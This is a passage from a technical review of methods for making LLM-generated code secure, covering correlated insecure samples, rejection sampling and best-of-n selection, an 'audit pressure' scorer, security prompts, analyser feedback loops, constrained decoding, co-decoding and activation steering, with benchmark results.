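| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.6% | 98% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48.6% | 96% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 54.6% | 98% | 64.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | almost 100% | 87.4% |

The last column shows the best that a perfect selector could do with five samples. A single program from Claude Sonnet 5.5 was good more often than the best of five from any other model. Some of the repeated failures are functional, but many concern security. In one task, a JavaScript function stores text from a user in a web response header, and all five programs by Qwen3-Coder-30B omitted the check for line breaks.

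Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, measured this repetition on a much larger scale. They had 12 models write programs for 899 tasks with functional and security tests: 819 Python tasks from SecCodePLT, 64 from CWEval and 16 of their own. Eleven of the models have open weights, and the twelfth is GPT-4.1-mini. Each model wrote six programs per task, three at a low temperature and three at a higher one, which makes the sampling more random. For 86% of the insecure programs that worked, all the other programs the same model wrote for that task were also insecure.

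A sibling is one of the two other programs the same model wrote for the same task at the same temperature, so the figure does not mean that all six programs were insecure. The samples are still far from independent. About 37% of the working programs were insecure, so two independent samples would both be insecure only 14% of the time.

Mixing models does not necessarily solve the problem. In the same data, the task explained 57% of the variance in whether a working program was insecure, and the model explained only 6%. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compares three models given identical requests for small automation tools. All three wrote folder-watching scripts that a malicious setting could direct to files outside the intended folder, and only three of the vulnerabilities found were unique to one model. However, *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box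 LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports that each model has its own mix of weaknesses, which recurs across different kinds of application. A second model may therefore help with some tasks, but less than it would if the models failed independently. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that combining two models raised the success rate on mathematics problems by 1.6 percentage points, whereas independent failures would have raised it by 5.

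### What a filter gains from more draws

As in the filter formula in the previous section, *p* is the share of draws that are insecure, *r* is the filter's recall and *f* is its false-positive rate. A draw is both secure and accepted with probability a = (1 − p)(1 − f). The probability that a draw is accepted, whether secure or not, is s = a + p(1 − r).

Rejection sampling returns a secure program at draw *k* if it rejects the first *k* − 1 programs and then accepts a secure one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding these probabilities for the first *n* draws gives

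P(secure program returned) = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

Iyengar derives the same formula for a random choice among all accepted programs. The part in square brackets is the chance that the filter accepts at least one program in *n* draws, and it approaches 1 as *n* grows. The factor *a*/*s* is the secure share of accepted programs and doesn't depend on *n*. More draws therefore make it more likely that the user gets a program, but they don't change the chance that an accepted program is insecure.

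This holds for a single task, but across tasks of different difficulty, the insecure share of accepted programs can rise. The table uses the filter from the previous section, with 80% recall and a 12% false-positive rate, and the two invented models above, which both write insecure code 30% of the time.

| Draws allowed | Accepted, equal risk on every task | Insecure among accepted | Accepted, a quarter of tasks always insecure | Insecure among accepted |
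|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 8.9% | 68% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 90% | 8.9% | 82% | 12.4% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 8.9% | 92% | 19.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 8.9% | 100% | 26.2% |

In the second model, nearly all the easy tasks get a program within two draws. The remaining draws go to tasks that will never get a secure program, and each draw carries another 20% chance that the filter accepts an insecure one. If an insecure program does as much harm as a secure one does good, two draws are best in this example. If it does four times as much harm, one draw is best.

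Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used the ordinary unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, as the filter, then used more thorough tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because programs for the hard tasks tended to pass the filter only after many attempts. When the harm of a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. The errors were functional, not security flaws, and the models are now old, but the argument applies to any filter that sometimes accepts bad programs.

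They also found that the accepted programs of weaker models were more often wrong, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. But Iyengar found that, among wrong programs, those by more capable models passed the ordinary tests more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A fixed set of tests therefore misses a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes, although the model makes fewer of them. Developers need to measure a filter's recall again whenever they change the model that writes the code.

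A filter can do more harm than good when there is only one attempt. Iyengar studied a coding agent that resolved 32.5% of a set of real software issues at the first attempt. Accepting only the fixes that a language model rated at least 50% likely to be correct lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some good fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. The best policy in that study used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more. A strict filter may still be worthwhile for a single attempt when a bad program is much worse than none, as is often true in security.

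### Choosing by score

Best-of-*n* avoids the fixed threshold, and with a perfect score it would always choose a secure program if one had been drawn. With an imperfect score, drawing more programs can make the result worse. For example, a scorer might order programs correctly except that it gives its best score to one kind of insecure program, perhaps one with elaborate input checks that miss the dangerous case. In this example, that kind makes up 1% of all programs, and another 29% are insecure in ways the scorer detects.

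Best-of-*n* then returns a secure program if at least one of the *n* draws is secure and none comes from the blind spot. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.29ⁿ. The insecure share of returned programs falls from 30% with one draw to 4.6% with four, then rises to 18% with 20 draws and 63% with 100, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a program from the blind spot.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general form of this calculation. Let *u* be the position of a program's score among all programs the model might write for the request, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let Q(u) be the share of programs at that position that are really good. The share of good results from best-of-*n* is

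V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As *n* grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates on the highest-scoring programs. With 64 draws, half of the chosen programs come from about the top 1% of scores. A scorer that is accurate on average can therefore still lead to bad choices if its errors are concentrated among the highest scores. The formula also shows that V(n) can fall only if Q(u) falls somewhere. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same rise and decline for a broad class of selection methods and proposes hedging, or selecting less aggressively on the score.

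Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models (models trained to score answers) on sets of 32 answers to each question in five areas. In Python programming, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average for six of the models. This happened with none of the models in the other four areas. For three of the six, picking the higher-scoring of two programs was worse than picking one at random. These reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test measured how well programs worked, not their security, so the result may not carry over to current security classifiers. It still shows that developers should test a scorer on labelled programs at the number of draws they plan to use. Gui and colleagues found that limiting the number of draws on this basis recovered about 9 percentage points for the six models.

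A scorer trained for security can help. *SecCodePRM* (2026) trains a model on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions to rate each step of a program. Using it to rank 20 programs per CWEval task raised the share of chosen programs that worked by 11% and the share that both worked and were secure by 13%. However, a general reward model without security training also clearly beat the baseline, so part of the gain probably comes from choosing better code overall.

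Another remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges, but this works only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar shows that, in the limit of many draws, voting improves the accepted answers only if it raises the acceptance rate of good answers by a larger factor than that of bad ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, and nine votes were no better than one. On difficult science questions, the judges' errors differed more, and nine votes raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

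### Audit pressure

Rahman and colleagues developed a security score called audit pressure for this kind of choice. It requires the token probabilities of a second model, the auditor (they used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B), but no training and no access to the model that wrote the programs.

The auditor receives the task and a finished program under each of two prompts. One asks it to review the code for vulnerabilities as an attacker would, and the other asks it to review the code for readability and style. Both tell it to output the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. Before the audit, the researchers remove all comments so that a remark such as "prevents path traversal" cannot influence the result.

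The auditor does not write a reply. Instead, the researchers enter the original program as if it were the reply and record the probability that the auditor gives each token *cₜ* after the tokens before it. The audit pressure on that token is

dₜ = log p(cₜ | style review) − log p(cₜ | security review).

The insecure version of `find_user` first differs from the secure one at a quotation mark. If the auditor gives this token a probability of 90% in the style review, where it has no reason to change the query, but 10% in the security review, the pressure on the token is log 9, or about 2.2. The auditor would be unlikely to keep a badly named variable in either review, so the pressure on that name would be close to zero.

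The method can also detect missing code. In the invoice example from the previous section, an auditor looking for vulnerabilities might give a high probability to an `if` statement that checks the owner before the deletion. It would then give a low probability to `db.execute`, and the pressure would appear on that line, just after the missing check.

A statement's score is the sum of the positive values of *dₜ* over its tokens. A program's score is the highest score among its statements, and the program with the lowest score is selected. Summing over the whole program would penalise secure programs, because they tend to be longer and small random differences accumulate with length.

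These scores have an interpretation as probabilities. Rahman and colleagues assume that a security review makes the same edits as a style review, plus independent edits for security. If *λₜ* is the chance that a security edit begins at token *t*, the chance of copying the token in the security review is the chance in the style review times (1 − λₜ). Therefore

dₜ = −log(1 − λₜ).

For the quotation mark, λₜ = 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 89%. The assumption does not hold exactly, because some tokens are more likely in the security review than in the style review. The method sets the pressure for these tokens to zero.

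The researchers also derive limits on how often such a score can pick correctly. Let *A* be the score's AUC among programs for the same task. For a pool of *g* secure and *b* insecure programs with independent scores,

Aᵇ ≤ P(pick is secure) ≤ 1 − (1 − A)ᵍ.

Audit pressure had an average AUC of 0.72 within tasks. With one secure program among six, the limits on its success rate are 19% and 72%, while a random pick would succeed 17% of the time. With five secure programs and one insecure, the limits are 72% and almost 100%. The same scorer can therefore look poor or excellent depending on how many programs in the pool are secure.

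For the main test, the researchers kept only programs that passed the functional tests, and only pools in which at least one of these was secure and at least one insecure. The results for the 11 open-weight models were:

| Method of choosing | Secure picks |
|---|---|
| Random | 54.0% |
| Fewest relevant static-analyser warnings | 55.7% |
| Highest average token probability when written | 64.7% |
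| Audit pressure, each model auditing its own programs | 67.5% |
| Yes/no question to the 32B auditor | 74.2% |
| Audit pressure from the 32B auditor | 74.3% |

The yes/no method asks the auditor whether a program contains a vulnerability and ranks programs by the probability of "Yes". It did as well as audit pressure with half the computation, so it is the better option for a developer who only wants to pick a program. The method can work even though language models used as judges often flag nearly all code as vulnerable. A judge that answers "Yes" for all six programs can still give the secure ones a lower probability of "Yes", which is enough to choose between them.

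Audit pressure can also help locate a vulnerability. It ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random order. The researchers took the correct locations from static-analyser findings, so this test under-represents missing checks. On a sample of 148 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right statement more often than audit pressure (70% against 54%), but chose a secure program less often (68% against 77%). The second comparison used 120 pools, and the difference could be due to chance.

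The gain also appeared on the 30% of tasks that the researchers had set aside while designing the method, where audit pressure beat a random pick by 19.9 percentage points. However, most of the programs were short Python functions by small or older models, and the tests for some tasks enforced limits that were not in the request and that no auditor could infer from the code.

Of almost 9,900 combinations of model and task, 1,305 had pools that contained both secure and insecure programs, so audit pressure increased the share of secure results across all combinations by only about 3 percentage points. In the other pools, the working programs were all secure or all insecure, or none worked, so no method of choosing could have made a difference.

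## Security instructions and analyser feedback to the model

Choosing among the programs a model writes for a task cannot help when they all have the same flaw, but changing the model's input sometimes can. The simplest change is to add a sentence asking for secure code. Developers can also give the model a list of likely weaknesses, an analyser's report on its first draft, or a warning as soon as it writes a flawed line. All of these methods need only black-box access to the model.

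### Plain security instructions

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, measured how much it helps to ask a model for secure code. They gave six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks from CyberNative, a dataset that pairs each programming question with a secure and an insecure answer. On average, the models wrote secure code for 21.8% of the tasks when the prompt did not mention security and for 84.3% when it asked for secure code.

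A security instruction probably helps less in ordinary programming than on the CyberNative questions. Some of these questions demand an unsafe method, so a model that follows them exactly writes insecure code. One asks for a C++ program that uses `strcpy`, which does not check lengths, to copy a 21-character sentence into a space for ten characters. The answer that Xu and colleagues present as safe copies only the first nine characters. They also did not test whether the CyberNative programs worked. They judged security with a small classifier trained on the same dataset, which agreed with human labels on 84% of 142 generated programs.

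The gain was smaller when tests checked both function and security. On CWEval, Xu and colleagues drew ten programs per task from each of six open-weight models. The security instruction raised the share of tasks with at least one working and secure program from 49.7% to 61.9%, while the share with at least one working program stayed at about 81%. On BaxBench, which tests complete web backends, the instruction raised Gemma 4 31B's rate of working and secure programs from 33.8% to 37.3%.

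The wording of the prompt also matters. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gave five other models 1,126 requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT, with different additions to the prompt. Telling a model to act as a security researcher did not reliably help. For most models, the flaws were least severe when the prompt listed what the analyser OpenGrep had found in ChatGPT's original answer. This evidence is weak, because OpenGrep also scored the new programs. In addition, the score was the average severity of the flaws found, so halving the number of flaws of every kind would not have changed it.

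### SecureForge

A developer can also search for a good instruction automatically. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-stage method to optimise a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each user's request.

The first stage finds harmless requests that lead to flawed code. A language model turns examples from the CWE catalogue into ordinary programming tasks and removes any mention of vulnerabilities. The target model attempts each task several times, and the system keeps the tasks for which Semgrep flags some of the programs.

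The second stage expands these tasks into a large and varied collection. A language model rewrites a task *x* as a different task *x′* that needs the same skills and libraries. The system estimates the probability p_fail that Semgrep will flag the target model's code for each task, then moves from *x* to *x′* with probability

min(1, p_fail(x′) / p_fail(x)).

If the old task leads to flagged code 60% of the time and the new one 30%, the system moves to the new task half the time and otherwise keeps the old one. It then rewrites whichever task it kept. The tasks can therefore drift far from the original while remaining likely to produce flaws. This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, and using the simple ratio of the two rates assumes that users are equally likely to make any fluent request and that rewriting *x* as *x′* is as likely as the reverse. Einstein and colleagues collected 80,000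 tasks this way.

The third stage improves the system prompt with an optimiser called GEPA. The target model attempts tasks using a candidate prompt. GPT-5.4 then reads the resulting programs, along with the line and CWE of each warning, and proposes a revised prompt. GEPA keeps the most successful prompts and repeats the process.

Einstein and colleagues tested the optimised prompts on ten models and 250 new tasks. The prompts reduced the share of programs with a Semgrep warning by up to 48%, while the share that passed functional tests stayed about the same. On 203 tasks from real sessions with coding agents, the share of programs that passed the tests without a warning rose by up to 13.5%. The method did not help with code injection (CWE-94) or missing authentication (CWE-306). Einstein and colleagues suggest that authentication depends on design decisions that a single file may not capture.

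The optimised prompts were compared with manual instructions, under which frontier models still produced flagged code 23% of the time. But those instructions were short. The published "secure" prompt is a request for production code without debugging traces, with no mention of security. A stronger version adds that the code must be secure and that static analysis will check it for CWEs. More careful instructions might close part of the gap between manual and optimised prompts. Semgrep was also used both to guide the optimisation and to measure its success, so the reduction in real vulnerabilities is uncertain.

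The optimisation is a one-off cost for each model. Einstein and colleagues put it at $150 on average, but the 50 million tokens they cite, at $15 per million, would cost $750.

### Naming the risks before writing

A general instruction does not specify which weakness to avoid. In BRACE, Xu and colleagues' method, a first model lists a few CWEs that could arise in the task. The system discards any that are not in MITRE's catalogue and adds the official descriptions and countermeasures for the rest to the request. The target model then writes the program. For `find_user`, the first model might list CWE-89, and the request would then include advice on preventing SQL injection.

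BRACE raised the average security rate of the six commercial models on CyberNative from 84.3% to 95.4%. In further tests on four small open-weight models, the rate was 91.2% with the chosen CWEs but 44.2% with randomly selected ones in the same format. CWE numbers and names without descriptions or countermeasures gave 88.0%. These results suggest that the models could apply the right defence when the prompt included the name of the relevant weakness. Three to five CWEs worked best, and listing 100 lowered the rate on C++ tasks to below 40%.

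On CWEval, BRACE raised the share of tasks with at least one working and secure program from 61.9% under the plain instruction to 69.6%. Most of this gain came from the four smaller models, which improved by 8 to 13 percentage points. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded on two more of the 119 tasks, and Gemma 4 31B on four more. Gemma 4 31B generated the list of risks for all six models, so the smaller ones may have benefited from a larger model's knowledge. On BaxBench, BRACE raised Gemma's combined rate from 37.3% to 42.2%, but the share of working backends fell from 64.6% to 62.0%. Generation on CWEval took about twice as long as with the plain instruction, or 1.5 to 1.9 times as long when the system reused a stored risk analysis.

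### Feedback on a finished draft

Risk analysis before writing cannot catch a mistake that arises from a particular implementation. Feedback loops therefore examine a draft and ask for changes:

```text
write a program
repeat up to n times:
    get feedback on the program
    if the feedback reports no problem:
        stop
    revise the program using the feedback
return the program
```

**Self-Refine**, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), uses the same model to write a draft, criticise it and revise it. The prompt for each revision includes all earlier drafts and criticism. The method was not designed for security. With GPT-4, it raised the share of programs successfully sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%, but it barely improved answers to mathematics problems. For 94% of these answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gains in mathematics exceeded 5% when an outside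 source indicated which answers were wrong. The same problem can arise in security, because a model is unlikely to fix a flaw it does not detect.

**FDSP**, or Feedback-Driven Security Patching, uses feedback from Bandit. In *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023) give the model its program and Bandit's report, and ask for several possible fixes. The model then tries each fix for several rounds until Bandit reports no issues. In one example, GPT-4 had inserted a table name into a query as text. It proposed using query parameters, accepting only approved table names, or using a library that builds the query. The first proposal does not work here, because databases accept parameters for values but not for table names. Generating several proposals makes it more likely that one will work.

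**PromSec**, by Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues (2024), rewrites the request instead of showing the model an analyser's report. If Bandit finds a weakness, the system converts the program into a graph, such as one showing the order in which its statements can run. A neural network then changes the graph, having been trained to reduce weaknesses while staying close to the original. The system turns the result back into code, and a language model writes a prompt that could have produced that code. This prompt becomes the next request, and the loop runs for up to 20 rounds.

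Each PromSec round relies on a description reconstructed from code, so requirements in the original request can get lost. Nazzal and colleagues checked whether the code kept its function mainly by measuring how similar the graphs were. They also ran 20 programs on random inputs, and all 20 gave the same outputs before and after PromSec changed them. That is a small sample, and the programs had at most two kinds of weakness.

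### Interrupting the model while it writes

A loop that rewrites the whole program takes a lot of computation, and by the time the program is finished, much of the code may depend on the flawed line. Lunghi and colleagues therefore run Semgrep each time the model completes a line, provided the unfinished program is valid Python. When Semgrep raises a warning, the system stops the model, removes the flagged code and adds the warning to the model's input. Lunghi and colleagues tested two versions of this system.

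In **Comment**, the model announces each block of code with a comment that begins "We will now". After a warning, the system goes back to the last such comment before the flagged line and inserts another one. If Semgrep flagged the query in `find_user`, the model would continue from this text:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    # We will now build the query
    # I will avoid this issue: SQL query built from user input
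```

In **Steering**, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it. It then adds the warning, its CWE and a recommended fix to the end of the user's request. GPT-5.2 wrote the recommendations in advance, one for each Semgrep rule. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore any recommendation that conflicts with the task. If the same warning appears again, the model writes the program again from the beginning, because the cause may be earlier in the code. For example, a model that has imported an unsafe library tends to use it.

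### How the feedback methods compare

Lunghi and colleagues compared these methods on SecEvalPlus, BaxBench and RiskyPy. They used DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, and allowed each method five rounds. The table gives combined rates, except in the output tokens column, where figures are relative to writing one program without guidance.

| Method | DeepSeek, SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek, BaxBench | DeepSeek, RiskyPy | Tokens, DeepSeek on RiskyPy | Qwen 72B, RiskyPy | Qwen 14B, RiskyPy |
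|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 31.4% | 38.9% | 52.5% | 1.0× | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| Self-Refine | 31.2% | 37.7% | 63.5% | 18.3× | 25.6% | 31.5% |
| FDSP with Bandit | 31.2% | 2.4% | 66.2% | 9.8× | 30.6% | 27.4% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 30.2% | 24.6% | 61.6% | 8.5× | 30.1% | 27.4% |
| PromSec | 29.3% | 38.1% | 44.7% | 24.1× | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| Comment | 34.3% | 38.9% | 45.7% | 1.9× | 35.2% | 31.5% |
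| Steering | 34.8% | 28.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× | 30.6% | 28.8% |

Only three gains in the study were statistically significant, all for DeepSeek on RiskyPy, and they came from Steering, Self-Refine and FDSP with Bandit. No method significantly helped either Qwen model on any benchmark, and none beat the unguided model on all three benchmarks. PromSec did worst on RiskyPy, perhaps partly because its release contains no trained graph network, so Lunghi and colleagues had to train their own.

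Steering came within 1.8 percentage points of FDSP on RiskyPy with less than a fifth of the tokens. That gap is equivalent to little more than one of the 73 tasks in the version used. But steering, which runs Semgrep after each line and restarts the model, was slower. It took 9.6 times as long as unguided generation, compared with 8.0 times for FDSP.

It is also unclear how much the analyser contributed. Self-Refine achieved nearly the same gain without an analyser. Comment, which passed on Semgrep's message without a recommended fix, lowered DeepSeek's combined rate on RiskyPy. Steering's gain may therefore come more from GPT-5.2's recommendations than from the warnings. The study did not test the simplest alternative, a plain request for secure code.

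The kind of fix needed explains some of the differences between models. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safe one takes a small local change. For warnings about this parser, Steering solved more cases than it broke with DeepSeek and, by a small margin, with the larger Qwen model. Removing `eval`, which runs text as code, often means restructuring the program. Steering solved 64% of these cases with DeepSeek and broke none. With the larger Qwen model, it solved 3% and broke 37%, and with the smaller one, it solved none and broke 32%.

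### Obeying a warning against the task

The most common warning on BaxBench, as mentioned earlier, concerned a setting that the task requires. Each backend runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own network address, and must accept connections on all addresses so that the tests can reach it:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")
```

Semgrep flags this line because it can expose a server to the public. A model that follows the warning typically changes the address to `127.0.0.1`, so the server accepts connections only from inside the container. The program still starts, but users and tests cannot reach it.

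Steering's prompt included an instruction to prioritise the task, but the models still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where Semgrep had flagged it and the unguided program worked. FDSP with Bandit had the same problem. Under it, 2.4% of DeepSeek's backends worked, and none from either Qwen model did.

Attacks also fail when they cannot reach the server. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's backends that an attack could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%.

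Models don't always remove required behaviour when an analyser flags it. Many RiskyPy tasks require a program to fetch a web address that the user supplies, which Semgrep also flags. DeepSeek kept this behaviour in 53% of cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing warnings that conflict with the specification before the model reads them, and passing on only those with a clear local fix. They also suggest letting a model contest a warning if it uses the specification to justify the flagged code.

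### Why the guiding analyser overstates success

These loops stop when the analyser reports no warnings, so nearly all their programs will pass that analyser's checks. A warning can disappear because the model fixed a vulnerability, but also because it changed safe code that was flagged by mistake, broke the program, or rewrote the flaw in a form that the analyser's rule does not match.

Lunghi and colleagues measured the difference on RiskyPy. For the two versions of FDSP, Comment and Steering, they counted the programs that worked and had no warnings, and all 12 combinations of method and model improved significantly. Only two improved significantly when a language model instead judged whether the programs were exploitable. DeepSeek with Steering gained 47.0 percentage points by the first measure and 11.9 by the second. FDSP guided by Semgrep reduced the share of the smaller Qwen model's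 programs that Semgrep flagged from 74.0% to 1.4%, but the combined rate also fell because many programs no longer worked.

The original FDSP results show a similar pattern. Alrashedy and colleagues checked GPT-4's programs for 470 Python tasks with Bandit, which had guided the repairs, and with CodeQL, which had not:

| Method | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 40.2% | 17.9% |
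| GPT-4 checks and fixes its own code | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 writes feedback, then revises | 24.8% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 receives Bandit's report | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

Bandit flagged less than a third as many programs after FDSP as after GPT-4's own feedback, but with CodeQL the difference was one percentage point. The later journal version, *Leveraging Static Analysis for Feedback-Driven Security Patching in LLM-Generated Code* (2025), reports reductions of up to 33% with Bandit and 12% with CodeQL. CodeQL misses many flaws too, and Alrashedy and colleagues did not run functional tests, so neither count shows how many programs both worked and were secure.

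A second analyser is a useful check only if its rules differ from those of the first. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns in Lunghi and colleagues' benchmarks, and the number of warnings from each rose and fell together on RiskyPy.

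## Changing token probabilities and internal activations during generation

A model given a security instruction can still generate an insecure token. Developers with white-box access can intervene at that point by overriding the choice of token or changing the activations from which the model computes token probabilities.

### Required and forbidden strings

Constrained decoding forces the program to contain certain strings and keeps others out. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied it to security in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, which also introduced CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 tasks in C, C++ and Python. One task asks for a C program that turns decimal numbers into text. C has two similar functions for this:

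```c
sprintf(buf, "%f", x);               /* writes as much text as it needs */
snprintf(buf, sizeof buf, "%f", x);  /* stops at the end of the buffer */
```

`sprintf` can write past the end of its output buffer (CWE-787), so the constraint for this task requires `snprintf` and forbids `sprintf`. Other constraints are templates, such as `if ({i} >= 0 && {i} < {size})` to check an array index.

To enforce the constraints, the system uses a form of beam search, which develops several partial programs at once. Fu and colleagues kept 25 and repeated these steps:

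1. Extend the partial programs with tokens sampled from the model, leaving out any token that might lead to a forbidden string.
2. Make further versions by adding the next token of a required string, however improbable the model considers it.
3. Group all versions by how much of the required strings they contain, and keep the most probable ones from each group.

Without the grouping, more probable continuations would often displace a version with a forced `snprintf` before it was complete. Some programs still end without a required string. The researchers discarded these and generated up to 100 programs per task to collect ten that met the constraints, so the method includes a form of rejection sampling.

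Adding constraints to the search raised the combined rate of six open-weight models by 9 to 17 percentage points. The largest model, CodeLlama-34B, improved from 49.0% to 60.9%, but its share of working programs fell from 81.7% to 69.8%. All six constrained models beat GPT-4, which scored 47.5%. That comparison favours the constrained models, because someone who knew the likely weakness in each task had written their constraints, and GPT-4 had none. Dai and colleagues later compared constrained decoding with other methods and found that all of them had limited effect.

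Fu and colleagues consider an undergraduate security course enough preparation for writing constraints. But whoever writes them must know in advance which function or check a task needs, and requiring a string does not guarantee that the code uses it correctly. A call to `snprintf` with the wrong buffer size satisfies the constraint and can still overflow. Lists of forbidden strings can also be incomplete. For SQL injection, the published constraints block joining a variable to text with `+`, `%` or `format`. In `find_user` they would block `+ name`, but not Python's newer notation `f"... '{name}'"`, which builds the same vulnerable query.

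### A small model that shifts the probabilities

Co-decoding replaces hand-written constraints with a small model trained on secure code. The small and large models each compute probabilities for the next token, and a rule combines them.

One family of rules, contrastive decoding, compares a small model trained on good examples with another trained on bad ones. DExperts, a 2021 method for controlling the tone of text, works this way. If *B* is the large model's probability for a token, and *S₊* and *S₋* are those of the two small models, the new probability is

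P(x) ∝ B(x) × [S₊(x) / S₋(x)]^α,

where *α* sets the strength and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the models give these probabilities for the insecure quotation mark and the secure question mark in `find_user`:

| Token | Large model | Small model, secure code | Small model, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Question mark | 20% | 90% | 30% |

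With *α* = 1, the question mark gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.9/0.3 = 0.6 and the quotation mark 0.8 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.114. After rescaling, the probability of the question mark is 84%.

CoSec, the best-known co-decoding method for security, dates from 2024 and uses only one small model. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the rule that it shares with its successor CoSec+ in *CoGATE*. The system draws a candidate token from the small model's probabilities *S* and accepts it if

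B(x) / S(x) > a,

where *a* is usually 0.3. Otherwise it draws a token from the large model. The final probability of a token is therefore

P(x) = S(x) × [1 if B(x)/S(x) > a, otherwise 0] + R × B(x),

where *R* is the chance that the system rejects the candidate.

With the probabilities above, the ratio for the question mark is 0.2/0.9 = 0.22, so the system rejects it. The small model proposes it 90% of the time, and after each rejection the large model picks it 20% of the time, so its final probability is 18%, slightly lower than the 20% without the small model. If the large model had given the question mark 40%, the ratio would be 0.44 and the final probability 90%. In this example, the rule helps only if the large model gives the secure token a probability above 27%.

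Another flaw, which Hu and colleagues point out, is that the system accepts candidates most readily when the small model gives no token a high probability, because the ratio grows as *S* shrinks. If the small model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, each gets 0.002%, and the system accepts any token to which the large model gives more than 0.0006%. It may then insert an almost random token. This can easily happen with a kind of code that was not in the small model's training data.

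CoGATE, Hu and colleagues' successor to CoSec+, uses the small model only if the probability of its most probable token exceeds a set threshold. A variant bases this decision on how concentrated the whole distribution is. Hu and colleagues tested CoGATE on six models from four families. With StarCoder-7B on CWEval, CoGATE produced at least one working and secure program in ten attempts for 35.2% of tasks, compared with 32.8% for CoSec+. The largest gain on any model was 12.6%. These figures are based on ten attempts per task, so the gain for a single program may differ.

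CoSec requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, and the small model must run at every step. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) lists slower generation and dependence on the small model's quality as CoSec's main drawbacks.

### Adding a security direction to the activations

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer passes on a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. For activation steering, researchers record the activations of one layer for many secure and insecure programs, average each group and subtract:

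v = average for secure code − average for insecure code.

While the model writes, the system adds a multiple of this difference to the layer's activations *h* at each token:

h ← h + α × v.

If a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for secure code and (1, 1) for insecure code, the difference would be (2, 0). With *α* = 0.5, the system would add 1 to the first activation and leave the second unchanged.

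**SCS-Code**, introduced by Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), uses one such direction for all weaknesses. They built the direction from 50 pairs of Python programs in the CyberNative dataset. Each prompt showed the model a secure and an insecure version, labelled A and B, and asked it to choose. The researchers appended each answer in turn and recorded the activations at the letter, so the two texts differed only in that letter. They then added the direction to the activations at a middle layer, where it had most often changed the model's choice. This requires negligible extra computation.

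These are the results on CodeGuard+, where CodeQL and another analyser, Sonar, judged security:

| Model | Working, before | Working, steered | Combined rate, before | Combined rate, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 53.1% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 78.8% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2% | 76.5% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 80.3% | 84.4% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
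| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1% | 65.7% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0% | 72.9% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

The combined rate rose for every model, but not always because the code became more secure. For Llama 3.1, the secure share of working programs barely changed (61.5% to 61.9%), so nearly all the gain came from more programs working. Subtracting the direction, which should have made the code less secure, also raised this model's combined rate slightly, to 50.6%. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama, whose working programs were secure about 5 percentage points more often. On CWEval, which uses security tests instead of analysers, steering raised the combined rate of four models by 1 to 3 points. DeepSeek-Coder improved from 16.8% to 20.1%.

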